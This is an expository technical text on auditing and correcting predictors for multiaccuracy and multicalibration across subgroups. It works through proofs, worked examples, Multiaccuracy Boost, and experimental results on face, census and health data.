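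One test of the adjustment used survey data from 134,094 Californian households and a model that predicted whether each household had a tablet computer. The audit checked up to 1,000 randomly generated subgroups, some with as few as ten members. Recalibrating the model lowered the adjusted measure from 0.057 to 0.017 but raised the worst subgroup's unadjusted D from 0.41 to 0.53, even though it greatly improved calibration over the whole population. For both unadjusted figures, a perfectly calibrated model would have had a D of about 0.2 in a subgroup of the same size.

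The adjustment can also hide serious errors in small subgroups. Before recalibration, a subgroup with 1 percent of the households and a D of 0.4 would have scored about 0.04, less than the 0.057 for the whole population. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that their measure emphasizes large groups until those are well calibrated. An auditor worried about a small group should report its error separately.

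### How far away is a multicalibrated predictor?

Another approach measures how much the predictions would have to change, on average, to become perfectly calibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) extend this measure to many subgroups in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration*. They argue that a good measure should reflect how much the predictions would have to change to become perfectly multicalibrated, and that an auditor should be able to estimate it from a finite sample.

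They show that two natural measures each fail one of these requirements. Suppose there are three equally common types of applicant, with true probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and everyone receives a prediction of 0.5. One subgroup contains the first two types, and the other contains the last two. The first subgroup is calibrated. The second would be calibrated if its predictions rose to 0.55, so the distance for the worst subgroup, weighted by size, is only about 0.03. But the middle type belongs to both subgroups and cannot receive both 0.5 and 0.55. The only predictor perfectly calibrated on both subgroups is p*, which is 0.33 away from the current predictions, so the worst-subgroup distance greatly understates how far they are from being calibrated on both.

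Measuring the distance to the nearest multicalibrated predictor solves that problem, but no auditor can reliably estimate this distance. If the third type's true probability is exactly 0.8, predicting 0.5 for everyone is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero. If the true probability is even slightly higher, the distance jumps to more than 0.3. No finite sample can rule out an arbitrarily small difference between the true probability and 0.8.

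Derhake and colleagues propose also requiring calibration on every intersection of subgroups. The middle type then becomes its own subgroup, and the distance is at least 0.3 in both cases. An auditor can estimate this measure by grouping people who belong to the same subgroups into cells and averaging the distance to calibration across cells.

This works best with a few large subgroups, because k subgroups can produce up to 2^k cells. Derhake and colleagues construct an example in which distinguishing a distance of 0 from a distance of 0.5 takes on the order of 2^(k/2) labelled cases, or about a million for 40 subgroups. Their general guarantee is also loose. With eight cells and an estimate of 0.01, its upper bound on the true distance exceeds 1, which is too high to be informative. A lender that can tolerate an error of 0.05 in each subgroup has little reason to reject the prediction of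 0.5 in the three-type example. For large classes of subgroups, the worst-subgroup error is the more practical measure.

Multiaccuracy has a similar gap between a predictor's error and its distance from the nearest multiaccurate predictor. Derhake and colleagues construct cases in which substantially reducing a small worst-subgroup error requires changing the predictor by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of subgroups. If the average outcome in every subgroup is known exactly, a linear program can compute the distance. They leave open whether an auditor can estimate the distance efficiently from samples.

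### Finding a violation is as hard as agnostic learning

The difficulty of auditing a large class C is closely related to that of weak agnostic learning, a standard problem in learning theory. A weak agnostic learner for C receives cases x with labels z between −1 and 1. If some c in C satisfies E[c(x)z] > ρ, the learner must return a function h with E[h(x)z] > τ, where τ is positive but may be smaller than ρ. The function h need not belong to C. "Agnostic" means that this guarantee requires no assumptions about how the labels arose.

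Such a learner can audit for multiaccuracy by taking the residual y − p(x) as the label z. If the predictor has an error above ρ on some c, c correlates with either z or −z, so running the learner on both finds a violation. An audit for multicalibration repeats this for each level set, with the residuals outside that level set replaced by zero. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this reduction to search for violations without going through every subgroup. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) extends the idea to outcomes with more than two classes by running a learner on the residuals for each class.

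An auditor can also serve as a weak agnostic learner. Start with any labels z, predict 1/2 for every case and draw an outcome y that is 1 with probability (1 + z)/2. The residual then averages z/2, so

E[c(x)(y − 1/2)] = E[c(x)z]/2.

If some c has a correlation above ρ with the labels z, the constant predictor has an error above ρ/2 on c. An auditor that detects errors of this size must then return an h on which the predictor has a violation, and the correlation of h with z is twice that violation. The argument applies to both multiaccuracy and multicalibration because the predictor has only one level set.

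Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also prove that learning a multicalibrated predictor is at least as hard as weak agnostic learning, even for a method that never runs an explicit audit. An algorithm that learns multicalibrated predictors can be trained on labels between −1 and 1, with the sign of its prediction used as h. Where the prediction is v, the average label is close to v, so the label times the sign of v averages about |v|. If a subgroup's average label is far from zero, calibration within the subgroup means that many of its predictions must also be away from zero, so h correlates with the labels.

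Multicalibration requires the learner to detect much weaker correlations than multiaccuracy does. For an average error of 0.1 in a subgroup that makes up 2 percent of the population, the correlation for multiaccuracy is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The 2017 definition of multicalibration, with ten bins, also counts an error of 0.1 in a bin that holds only 1 percent of that subgroup. The correlation is then 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002, a hundred times smaller.

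Some classes have efficient weak agnostic learners, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the general problem as notoriously hard. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017) found that checking a fairness requirement on a classifier's false positive rates is also computationally hard when there are too many subgroups to list. With a rich class, an auditor usually has to rely on methods such as decision trees, which often find errors but cannot guarantee that none remain.

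### When group membership is missing

The checks so far require the auditor to know who belongs to each subgroup, but privacy rules or incomplete records may leave out attributes such as race or sex. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound a predictor's multiaccuracy and multicalibration errors using a proxy that predicts membership from other features. Someone with access to the missing attribute has to train the proxy and measure how often it is wrong, but the auditor never needs data that includes both the attribute and the outcome for the same person.

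If e is the proportion of the whole population that the proxy misclassifies, then

error on the true subgroup ≤ error on the proxy subgroup + min(e, √(MSE × e)),

where MSE is the predictor's mean squared error. The bound holds for both multiaccuracy and multicalibration errors, weighted by subgroup size. The second term limits the effect of people whom the proxy puts in the wrong group. Each of them can change the total by at most 1, which gives e. If the predictor's residuals are usually small, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the tighter limit √(MSE × e).

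Bharti and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the true groups but hid the relevant attributes from the auditor. They calculated a bound for each model, corrected the model on the proxy subgroups, and recalculated the bound. The results below are for decision trees.

| Task | Hidden attributes | Bound before | Bound after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income above $50,000 | Race | 0.21 | 0.13 |
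| Predicting public health insurance coverage | Sex | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays | Race and sex | 0.42 | 0.13 |

Two other X-ray models had bounds of 0.11 and 0.12 before any correction. Their errors on the proxy subgroups were only about 0.03, so most of each bound came from errors in the proxies. Correcting the models made almost no difference.

These bounds are of little use for small groups. A subgroup's size-weighted error can never exceed its share of the population, so a bound of 0.13 adds no information about a subgroup that makes up 5 percent of the population. The bound is useful only when the proxy's error rate is well below the subgroup's share. Bharti and colleagues also warn that proxies for sensitive attributes can compromise privacy or reinforce discrimination.

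### When outcomes are missing

Futami and Ishida consider the opposite problem, in which the auditor knows the subgroups but lacks ordinary outcome labels. A hospital may have a list of confirmed cases of a disease, for example, without knowing who else has it. If the hospital knows the proportion π of the population with the disease, it can use the identity

E[c·w·(y − p)] = π·E[c·w | y = 1] − E[c·w·p].

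The first term on the right requires only confirmed cases, and the second requires only predictions for a random sample of the population. Suppose 20 percent of people have the disease and 30 percent of confirmed cases are over 70. People over 70 with the disease then make up 6 percent of the population. If the model's predictions imply only 4.5 percent, it underestimates how common the disease is in this group, with a size-weighted error of 0.015. The method assumes that the confirmed cases are representative of everyone with the disease. The result also depends on π. Using 22 percent instead of 20 would raise the estimated error to 0.021.

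The same approach works with two unlabelled samples if the auditor knows the proportion of positive cases in each and the proportions differ. A third version uses only positive cases, each with a confidence r(x), the probability that someone with those features is positive. It multiplies each case's contribution by 1 − p(x)/r(x), so a small error in r(x) can have a large effect when r(x) is low.

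Checking many subgroups adds relatively little sampling error. For finite classes of subgroups and weighting functions, Futami and Ishida show that the error shrinks at a rate of √(log(2|C||W|)/n), where |C| and |W| are the sizes of the two classes and n is the size of each sample. Going from one test to 775,200, enough for ten bins in each of 77,520 subgroups, multiplies this expression by only about 4.5.

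Experiments on four tabular datasets and six types of model compared these estimates with ones from fully labelled data. The estimates from confirmed cases and from pairs of unlabelled samples mostly agreed closely with the fully labelled ones. Several estimates from confidences did not, probably because a separate model had supplied the confidences and its errors carried over. With exact confidences on artificial data, the estimates from confidences also converged at the expected rate.

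## How do you correct a predictor whose subgroup averages are wrong?

When a predictor's average is wrong in a subgroup, you can fix it by adding the same amount to every prediction there. Because subgroups overlap, this can make the average wrong in another subgroup, which then needs its own correction. The corrections always end. When the collection of subgroups C is small enough to list, ordinary regression achieves the same result in one step.

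### Shifting one subgroup at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe the simplest method, which gives everyone a prediction of 1/2 and then repeats these steps:

1. Take a subgroup S in C and compute the gap δ, which is its average outcome minus its average prediction.
2. If δ is above α or below −α, add δ to every prediction in S.
3. Change any prediction below 0 to 0 and any prediction above 1 to 1.
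4. Go on to the next subgroup, and stop after a full pass through C with no corrections.

When the method stops, every gap is at most α, so the predictor is multiaccurate on C.

A lender can also start with a finished model and correct its predictions using held-out labelled data, without retraining the model. This is called post-processing. To score a new applicant, the lender runs the original model and then applies, in order, the corrections for every subgroup the applicant belongs to.

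The average outcomes do not change during the run, so the lender can estimate them all from one sample. If the sample has at least 10,000 members of each of the 77,520 groups defined by four attributes, then by Hoeffding's inequality all the estimates are within 2.7 percentage points of the true averages, with at least 95 percent confidence.

Step 3 can leave part of a gap uncorrected. Suppose half of a subgroup has predictions of 0.9, the other half has predictions of 0.3, and 80 percent of the subgroup repay. The gap is 0.2, so the predictions become 1.1 and 0.5, and step 3 lowers the first to 1. The new average is 0.75, which is still 0.05 too low. Further corrections raise only the second half's predictions, which approach 0.6.

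### Why the corrections come to an end

The proof follows the average squared distance between the predictor and the true probabilities, E[(p*(x) − p(x))²]. The lender cannot compute this distance, but it is enough to know that every correction reduces it. Let S have a share s of the population, and write E_S for an average over S. The gap δ is the average of p* − p in S, so adding δ reduces the distance by

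s · E_S[(p* − p)² − (p* − p − δ)²] = s · (2δ · E_S[p* − p] − δ²) = s · δ².

Step 3 can only reduce it further. Since p* is between 0 and 1, moving a prediction back into that range brings it closer to p*.

Let γ be the share of the smallest subgroup in C. The method makes a correction only if the gap is larger than α, so each correction reduces the distance by more than α²γ. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, because no true probability is more than 1/2 away from 1/2, and it cannot fall below zero. The method therefore makes at most 1/(4α²γ) corrections.

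With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.02, the limit is 5,000 corrections. It does not depend on the number of subgroups, although each pass has to check all of them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also allow the averages to be estimated with errors of up to α/4. Each correction then reduces the distance by at least 3α²γ/16, which raises the limit in this example to about 26,700, though both limits are O(1/(α²γ)).

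By the same calculation, each correction lowers the squared error over the whole population when the averages are exact, although it can make the predictions worse for some people.

### Two overlapping groups

Suppose a population is split into three equal cells. The first contains people only in group A, the second people in both A and B, and the third people only in B. Their true rates are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, so the average outcome is 0.7 in A and 0.4 in B. The table starts from a prediction of 0.5 for everyone and corrects A and B in turn.

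| Correction | Shift | A only (true rate 0.9) | Both (0.5) | B only (0.3) | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0667 |
| 1: group A | +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.0400 |
| 2: group B | −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0133 |
| 3: group A | +0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0067 |
| 4: group B | −0.05 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.0050 |
| 5: group A | +0.025 | 0.825 | 0.575 | 0.25 | 0.0046 |
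| 6: group B | −0.0125 | 0.825 | 0.5625 | 0.2375 | 0.0045 |
| Limit | | 0.833 | 0.567 | 0.233 | 0.0044 |

In the limit, both group averages are right, but every cell is off by 0.067. The predictions are too low for people in only one group and too high for people in both.

After the second correction, the predictions for two of the three cells were exactly right. Later corrections made those two less accurate while bringing the first cell closer to its true rate. A lender with a tolerance of 0.1 would have stopped after the second correction. With a tolerance of 0.01, the method stops after six corrections, far fewer than the proof's upper bound of 3,750.

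Repeating the corrections cannot remove the remaining error, because the two averages do not determine three predictions. For any t that keeps them between 0 and 1, the predictions 0.9 − t, 0.5 + t and 0.3 − t give the right average in both groups. The method approaches t = 0.067, the solution closest to its starting point. A better starting point, such as 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, would shrink the errors to 0.033. Adding either the overlap or the whole population to C would leave t = 0 as the only solution. Another remedy is to correct level sets within each group, as multicalibration requires.

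### Multiaccuracy from ordinary regression

The shifts in the table add up to +0.333 for A and −0.267 for B. Least-squares regression finds the same two numbers directly. Start with an initial predictor p₀ and choose weights λ_c to minimize the squared error of

p(x) = p₀(x) + Σ_c λ_c c(x).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each weight is zero, which means that

E[c(x)(y − p(x))] = 0 for every c in C.

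As *Ridge Boosting is Both Robust and Efficient* (2025) points out, this is multiaccuracy with zero error. Unless step 3 takes effect, correcting one subgroup at a time solves this regression one weight at a time. Regression models usually also include a constant term, which has the same effect as adding the whole population to C. In the three-cell example, a constant term would make all three predictions exactly right.

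Least squares can produce predictions below 0 or above 1. Clipping them to this range lowers the squared error but can make the subgroup averages wrong again. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* suggests alternating between least squares and clipping until the predictions converge.

Logistic regression avoids the problem because its predictions, p(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−Σ_c w_c c(x))), are always between 0 and 1. It minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p(x) for a positive outcome and −log(1 − p(x)) for a negative one. The derivative of the average loss with respect to w_c is E[c(x)(p(x) − y)], which is zero at the minimum, so the fitted model is again multiaccurate with zero error. In the three-cell example, the model without a constant term predicts 0.824, 0.576 and 0.224. Both group averages are right, but each cell is off by 0.076.

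These results hold on the training data. With thousands of subgroups, a regression will partly fit noise, and the averages may be wrong on new cases. A common safeguard is to add a penalty of α Σ_c |w_c| to the loss, which keeps most weights small or zero. At the new minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each weight has to balance the derivative of the penalty, which is never larger than α in size. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* uses this argument to prove that the fitted model is multiaccurate with tolerance α, meaning that each subgroup's average error, multiplied by the subgroup's share of the data, is at most α in size.

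Boosting, which builds a predictor by adding many simple functions one after another, can give a similar guarantee. Adding the best multiple of a function b to a predictor lowers its squared error by E[b(x)(y − p(x))]²/E[b(x)²]. If no available b can lower the squared error by more than α, then

|E[b(x)(y − p(x))]| ≤ √(α · E[b(x)²]).

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) proves a bound of this form for its own boosting method. The bound holds without rounding the predictions into bins, because multiaccuracy does not depend on level sets. If a subgroup makes up 2 percent of the population and α = 0.0001, its average error is at most √(0.0001/0.02), or about 0.07.

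A predictor with low overall error can still have inaccurate subgroup averages. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) notes that flexible models such as random forests often have lower squared error than a linear model but no less subgroup bias. A linear regression with an indicator for each subgroup among its features gets the subgroup averages right on its training data, even if it fits individual cases badly. The usual training of a random forest does not ensure this.

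### Multiaccuracy Boost

A regression needs a column of data for every subgroup. This is impractical if C is too large to list, and impossible if nobody recorded who belongs to which group. Kim and colleagues designed Multiaccuracy Boost for these cases. It needs only the outputs of the initial model, a set of labelled cases and an auditor. It works as follows:

1. Split all cases by the initial model's classification. One part contains cases with an initial prediction of at most 1/2, and the other contains the rest.
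2. Using new labelled data, have the auditor fit a function h, with values between −1 and 1, to the current errors p(x) − y. Do this once for the whole population and once for each part.
3. Keep the h with the largest value of E[h(x)(p(x) − y)]. If this value is at most α, stop.
4. Otherwise, multiply the odds of each prediction, p(x)/(1 − p(x)), by exp(−ηh(x)), where η is a step size. Then return to step 2.

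Suppose η is 1 and h is 0.5 for some applicants, meaning their predictions appear too high. The update multiplies their odds by about 0.61. A prediction of 0.8 has odds of 4, which fall to 2.43, so the prediction becomes 0.71. A prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.38. The update keeps predictions between 0 and 1, so they don't need to be clipped, but it can't change a prediction of exactly 0 or 1, even if that prediction is wrong.

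The split makes the requirement stricter than multiaccuracy on C, because the auditor takes the initial prediction into account. For example, the auditor can now find the errors in the earlier four-cell table, because the predictions of 0.2 and 0.8 fall into different parts. The requirement is still much weaker than multicalibration, because there are only two parts and they stay fixed when the predictions change.

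Kim and colleagues ask for new data in every round, because an auditor that keeps reusing the same cases will eventually fit their noise. That can take a lot of data, since dividing 855 labelled images over five rounds would leave only 171 for each. For small samples, they suggest using all the data in every round and adding noise to limit overfitting.

### How many rounds it takes

The proof that Multiaccuracy Boost stops resembles the earlier one, but it follows the cross-entropy loss instead of the squared distance. An update with step size η lowers the average loss by at least

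η · E[h(x)(p(x) − y)] − η² · E[h(x)²].

Kim and colleagues allow for some error in the estimates, so the first expectation is only guaranteed to be at least α/2. The second is at most 1. With η = α/4, the loss falls by at least α²/16 in each round, so if the initial loss is L, there can be at most 16L/α² rounds. A better initial model has a smaller L and therefore a lower limit.

For L = 0.3 and α = 0.01, the limit is 48,000 rounds. α bounds a subgroup's average error multiplied by its share of the population, so limiting the average error to 0.05 in a subgroup with 2 percent of the population requires α = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The limit then rises to 4.8 million rounds. Much of this increase comes from the rough bound on E[h(x)²]. If h is zero outside the subgroup, E[h(x)²] is at most 0.02, and a larger step size lowers the limit to 96,000 rounds.

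Kim and colleagues also propose a faster version, in which the auditor fits the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction, giving more weight to confident mistakes. The number of rounds then grows only with log(1/α), but the proof assumes that the auditor can approximate the derivative well. If it cannot, the procedure stops, even if the loss is still large.

### From average predictions to classification errors

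Multiaccuracy concerns average predictions, but Kim and colleagues mostly measure classification error, which is the share of cases on the wrong side of 1/2. They give a condition under which the first limits the second. Suppose a subgroup S has a share of at least γ, and some function c in C is close to +1 for negative cases in S, −1 for positive cases in S and 0 outside S. If the average difference from this pattern is at most τ, a multiaccurate predictor has a classification error in S of at most

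2(α + τ)/γ.

Errors cannot cancel under this c because its sign matches that of p(x) − y for every case in S. With γ = 0.2 and α = τ = 0.005, the classification error is at most 10 percent. But C must contain a function that nearly determines the labels in S. This may be realistic for recognizing objects in images but is less so for loans, where applicants with identical features can have different outcomes.

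Another result limits how much damage the corrections can do. Kim and colleagues call it the "do-no-harm" property. If S has a share of at least γ, the auditor checks S in both directions, and α is at most βγ, then

new classification error in S ≤ 3 × old classification error in S + 4β.

The proof depends on the split. Take the members of S whom the initial model classified as positive, and suppose a fraction e of them are actually negative. Because the final predictor passes the audit on this part, their average outcome exceeds their average prediction by at most a small amount b. Suppose the final predictor classifies a fraction f of them as negative although they are positive. Each of these people has a prediction of at most 1/2 and an outcome of 1, so they add at least f/2 to the difference between the average outcome and the average prediction. The actual negatives can reduce this difference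 by at most e. So f/2 − e ≤ b, and therefore f ≤ 2e + 2b.

The final predictor may also misclassify the actual negatives, which brings the error to at most 3e + 2b. The same argument applies to the members whom the initial model classified as negative. In each part, b equals β divided by that part's share of S, so averaging the two parts' errors gives the bound.

Without the split, there would be no such limit: the reversed predictor described earlier is wrong about everyone but still has the right average.

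### Results on faces

In their main experiments, from 2018, Kim and colleagues corrected the male-or-female face classifier from the previous section, which they had trained on more than 200,000 images of celebrities. They corrected it once with LFW+a, a collection with a similar mix of people, and once with PPB, the smaller and more balanced set from that section's audit. The auditor received no labels for race or skin colour in either case. For comparison, they also retrained the network's last two layers on the same audit data, which requires access to the network itself.

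| Test data | Group | Share (%) | Initial error (%) | After Multiaccuracy Boost (%) | After retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Women | 21.0 | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 |
| LFW+a | Men | 79.0 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| LFW+a | Black women | 2.1 | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 |
| LFW+a | Black men | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| PPB | Dark-skinned women | 21.4 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| PPB | Dark-skinned men | 25.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
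| PPB | Light-skinned women | 23.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PPB | Light-skinned men | 30.4 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Multiaccuracy Boost stopped after seven rounds on LFW+a and five on PPB. It greatly reduced the errors for women on both datasets. Retraining did better with all 855 PPB audit images, but Multiaccuracy Boost did better when Kim and colleagues used smaller audit sets. The PPB test set has only 415 people, so these percentages represent few individuals. Among about 88 dark-skinned women, errors fell from 35 to 11 with Multiaccuracy Boost and to 6 with retraining.

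The table corrects an apparent mistake in the original paper, which lists Black men as 18.8 percent of the LFW+a data and non-Black women as 2.7 percent. Those figures would make women 4.8 percent of the data, but the paper's table lists them as 21.0 percent. Swapping the two figures makes the totals agree, apart from rounding.

The overall LFW+a result also looks wrong. Kim and colleagues report that the correction reduced total error from 5.4 to 4.1 percent, but their figures for women and men imply a reduction to only 4.9 percent. Retraining reached 3.8 percent. The discrepancy also affects the previous section's comparison of auditor features, in which features from a separate network had the lowest reported overall error on LFW+a. If the error is 4.9 percent, those features did worse than the classifier's own second-to-last layer, which gave 4.5 percent.

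### Why errors rose for men

On LFW+a, the error rate for men more than quadrupled. In a test set of 6,880 images, the reported rates amount to about 170 fewer errors for women and 136 more for men. Most of the initial network's errors were women classified as men, so the corrections had to move many predictions towards "female". Some men's predictions probably moved too because their features resembled those of the misclassified women.

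This increase is consistent with the do-no-harm bound if α is at least about 0.0022. The bound is three times the old error, which is 2.1 percent, plus 4β, which can then cover the remaining 1.1 points. With α = 0.01, the bound permits an error of 7.2 percent for men, ten times the original rate. The name "do no harm" is therefore misleading for groups that start with very few errors.

The bound also may not apply here. It requires the auditor to check the group of men in both directions, but the auditor had no gender column and used ridge regression on image features. Unless those features can identify men almost exactly, the theorem gives no guarantee for men. Retraining has no such guarantee either way, but it increased men's error by less.

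### Results on income and disease

In two further experiments, the audit data came from the same population as the training data. The first used the Adult data set, which contains census records from 45,222 people, to predict who earned more than $50,000. A neural network was trained on 27,145 of these records, and a decision tree of depth five was used to audit it on another 3,017. Neither model was given race or gender.

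The second experiment used 60 features of 40,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Kim and colleagues generated labels for an artificial disease, using a different polynomial for each combination of age group and gender, then withheld age and gender from both the network and the auditor. They trained the network on 32,000 people and audited it on 4,000. In both experiments, they compared Multiaccuracy Boost with separate networks trained on the audit data for each of four subgroups.

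| Data | Group | Share (%) | Initial error (%) | After Multiaccuracy Boost (%) | Separate networks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Everyone | 100 | 19.3 | 14.7 | 19.7 |
| Adult | Women | 32.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 9.5 |
| Adult | Men | 67.7 | 24.2 | 18.3 | 24.6 |
| Adult | Black people | 9.7 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| Adult | White people | 90.3 | 20.3 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| UK Biobank | Everyone | 100 | 18.9 | 16.0 | 19.5 |
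| UK Biobank | Older women | 15.0 | 36.8 | 26.5 | 37.6 |
| UK Biobank | Older men | 19.7 | 10.9 | 9.0 | 10.3 |
| UK Biobank | Younger women | 24.6 | 24.9 | 22.7 | 29.3 |
| UK Biobank | Younger men | 40.7 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 11.3 |

The paper also appears to swap the shares of Black and White people in the Adult data. It lists 90.3 percent as Black, but its figures for Black women and Black men add up to 9.7 percent, so the table here uses the corrected shares.

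Errors fell in every group in both experiments. The correction on the Adult data took 50 rounds and helped White men most, reducing their error from 24.9 to 18.3 percent, while the error for Black women fell only from 4.8 to 4.5 percent. These broad gains suggest that the initial network could have been more accurate for almost everyone. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that suboptimal training may explain some of their results but doubt that it explains all of them.

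In the UK Biobank experiment, the predictor improved most for older women, who were the smallest group and had the highest initial error. Their labels also followed the simplest rule, a polynomial of degree one, which may have made the network's mistakes easier for a small decision tree to find.

The separate networks are a weak comparison in both cases because they learned only from the audit data, which for Black women in the Adult experiment meant about 145 people. Multiaccuracy Boost started from a network trained on tens of thousands of people. A stronger test would have retrained the original network with the audit data included.

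## How do you make a predictor calibrated on every subgroup?

The method in the previous section shifts the predictions for a whole subgroup at once, so it can leave overestimates and underestimates that cancel out. For multicalibration, you apply the same kind of shift to smaller sets of people in the same subgroup who have similar predictions.

### Shifting one cell at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide the range of predictions into bins of width λ. The members of a subgroup whose predictions fall in the same bin form a cell. The algorithm starts with a prediction of 1/2 for everyone, or with the predictions of an existing model, and repeats these steps:

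1. Take a cell that contains at least a fraction αλ of its subgroup, and compute the gap between its average outcome and its average prediction.
2. If the gap is too large, add it to every prediction in the cell. Change any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1.
3. Go on to the next cell, and stop after a full pass through all cells with no shifts.

Finally, the algorithm replaces each prediction with the average prediction in its bin. This limits the number of distinct predictions and moves each original prediction by less than λ, so the final predictor is multicalibrated with a tolerance of α + λ.

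The table below shows the algorithm applied to the earlier four-cell example, in which groups A and B each have predictions of 0.2 and 0.8. Everyone in a cell is assumed to have the same true probability.

| Step | Cell | Shift | New prediction | Average squared distance to p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 0.04 |
| 1 | A, predicted 0.2 | +0.2 | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 2 | A, predicted 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.02 |
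| 3 | B, predicted 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 4 | B, predicted 0.8 | +0.2 | 1 | 0 |

Each cell holds a quarter of the population and has a gap of 0.2, so each shift reduces the average squared distance by 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01.

The algorithm also solves the previous section's example of overlapping groups, where the true rates were 0.9 for people only in A, 0.5 for people in both groups and 0.3 for people only in B. Correcting group averages left every prediction off by 0.067, but this algorithm corrects each cell separately. It again starts at 0.5 for everyone and raises all of A to 0.7. The members of B now fall into two bins, so it lowers those at 0.5 to 0.3 and those at 0.7 to 0.5. On the next pass, it raises the members of A who are still at 0.7 to 0.9, which makes all three predictions exactly right.

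To score a new applicant, the lender applies the shifts in order as before, but before each one also checks whether the applicant's current prediction is in the right bin. The number of checks depends on the number of shifts, not on the number of subgroups in C. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to prove that a multicalibrated predictor never needs to be much more complex than the rules that define the subgroups, even when p* is extremely complex.

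If C is too large to list, the algorithm can use a weak agnostic learner to find a function h in a bin, then subtract a small multiple of h from the predictions there. This brings the predictor closer to p* even if h does not correspond to any subgroup in C.

### Why the shifts come to an end

The proof again follows the average squared distance to p*. Suppose a cell has a share β of the population and a true gap g, and the algorithm's estimate of the gap is off by e. Shifting the cell by g − e reduces the distance by

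β · (2(g − e)g − (g − e)²) = β · (g² − e²).

The algorithm shifts a cell only if its true gap is at least α/2, and its estimates are accurate to within α/4. Each shift therefore reduces the distance by at least 3α²β/16. If every subgroup has a share of at least γ, the smallest cell it tests has a share of αλγ. The distance starts at no more than 1/4, so there can be at most

4/(3α³λγ)

shifts. With α = 0.05, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, the limit is about 5.3 million. The corresponding limit for correcting subgroup averages was 26,700, which is smaller by a factor of αλ, or 200 in this example. These are worst-case limits, and both worked examples above needed only four shifts.

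### Why the same data can mislead the algorithm

Unlike the subgroups in C, the cells depend on the current predictions, which depend on earlier estimates from the same data. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis. The usual error bounds do not apply, because they assume that the cells do not depend on the outcomes in the data.

The resulting errors can be large. Suppose everyone has a true probability of 1/2, the lender has 10,000 labelled cases, and C contains 400 random subgroups that each include half the population. By chance, about half of these subgroups will have an outcome rate above the sample average. Let each person's score be the number of above-average subgroups they belong to minus the number of below-average ones. In the highest-scoring half of the sample, about 56 percent of people will have positive outcomes. The standard error for a set of 5,000 people chosen in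 advance is only 0.7 percentage points, so this would look like overwhelming evidence that a prediction of 1/2 is too low for this group, even though it is correct.

An algorithm that shifts each subgroup's predictions by its apparent gap does something similar. People who belong to many subgroups whose average outcomes are high by chance end up with higher predictions, so the algorithm fills the upper bins according to the noise in people's outcomes.

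One remedy is to collect new data for every estimate, but this can require a very large sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead limit how much the algorithm learns about the data.

### Guess and check

In their method, the algorithm never sees the data directly. It sends a cell and the cell's current average prediction to a separate procedure, which they call a guess-and-check oracle. The oracle's answer depends on how far this guess is from the cell's average true probability:

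- If the difference is less than α/2, the oracle only confirms that the guess is close enough.
- If the difference is more than α, it returns an estimate that is accurate to within α/4.
- For differences in between, it may do either.

With α = 0.1, a guess of 0.2 passes if the true average is 0.23. If the true average is 0.4, the guess fails and the oracle returns a number between 0.375 and 0.425. In the example with 400 random subgroups, the gaps due to chance are usually below one percentage point, so every guess of 0.5 would pass. The algorithm would leave all predictions at 0.5, and the oracle's answers would not reveal which subgroups had higher averages by chance.

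The algorithm may run a huge number of tests, but most only return a confirmation. Each numerical answer leads to a shift, so the bound on shifts also limits how many numerical answers the oracle returns.

The oracle also adds random noise to its comparisons and answers to make them differentially private, which means that changing one person's data has very little effect on the probability of any sequence of answers. Researchers developed differential privacy to protect personal data, but it also prevents overfitting. The answers determine which cells the algorithm tests, so the choice of cells cannot depend much on any one person in the sample. Outcome rates in those cells must therefore be close to the rates in the population.

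The data this requires grows much more slowly with the number of confirmations than with the number of numerical answers. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' method needs about √(1/(αβ)) times as much data as testing cells fixed in advance, where β is the share of the smallest cell. With the values used above, β is 0.0001 and the factor is about 450. Collecting new data for every shift would multiply the requirement by about 4 million. Both figures ignore constants and logarithms.

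### Does multicalibration make a model less accurate?

If a lender starts from an existing model and estimates every gap exactly, each shift reduces the predictions' average squared distance from p*. Only the final averaging within bins can increase that distance, by at most λ/2.

But multicalibration by itself does not preserve accuracy. Suppose the algorithm starts by predicting 1/2 in every cell of the four-cell example, instead of starting from the existing predictions. Both groups have an average outcome of 0.5, so the algorithm stops immediately. This constant prediction is perfectly multicalibrated on A and B, but its average squared distance to p* is 0.13, more than three times the original model's.

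Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoid this by adding the existing model's level sets to C. In the example, the algorithm must also calibrate its predictions among the people to whom the old model gave 0.2 and those to whom it gave 0.8. It first moves the predictions for these two sets from 0.5 back to 0.2 and 0.8, then makes the same four shifts as before.

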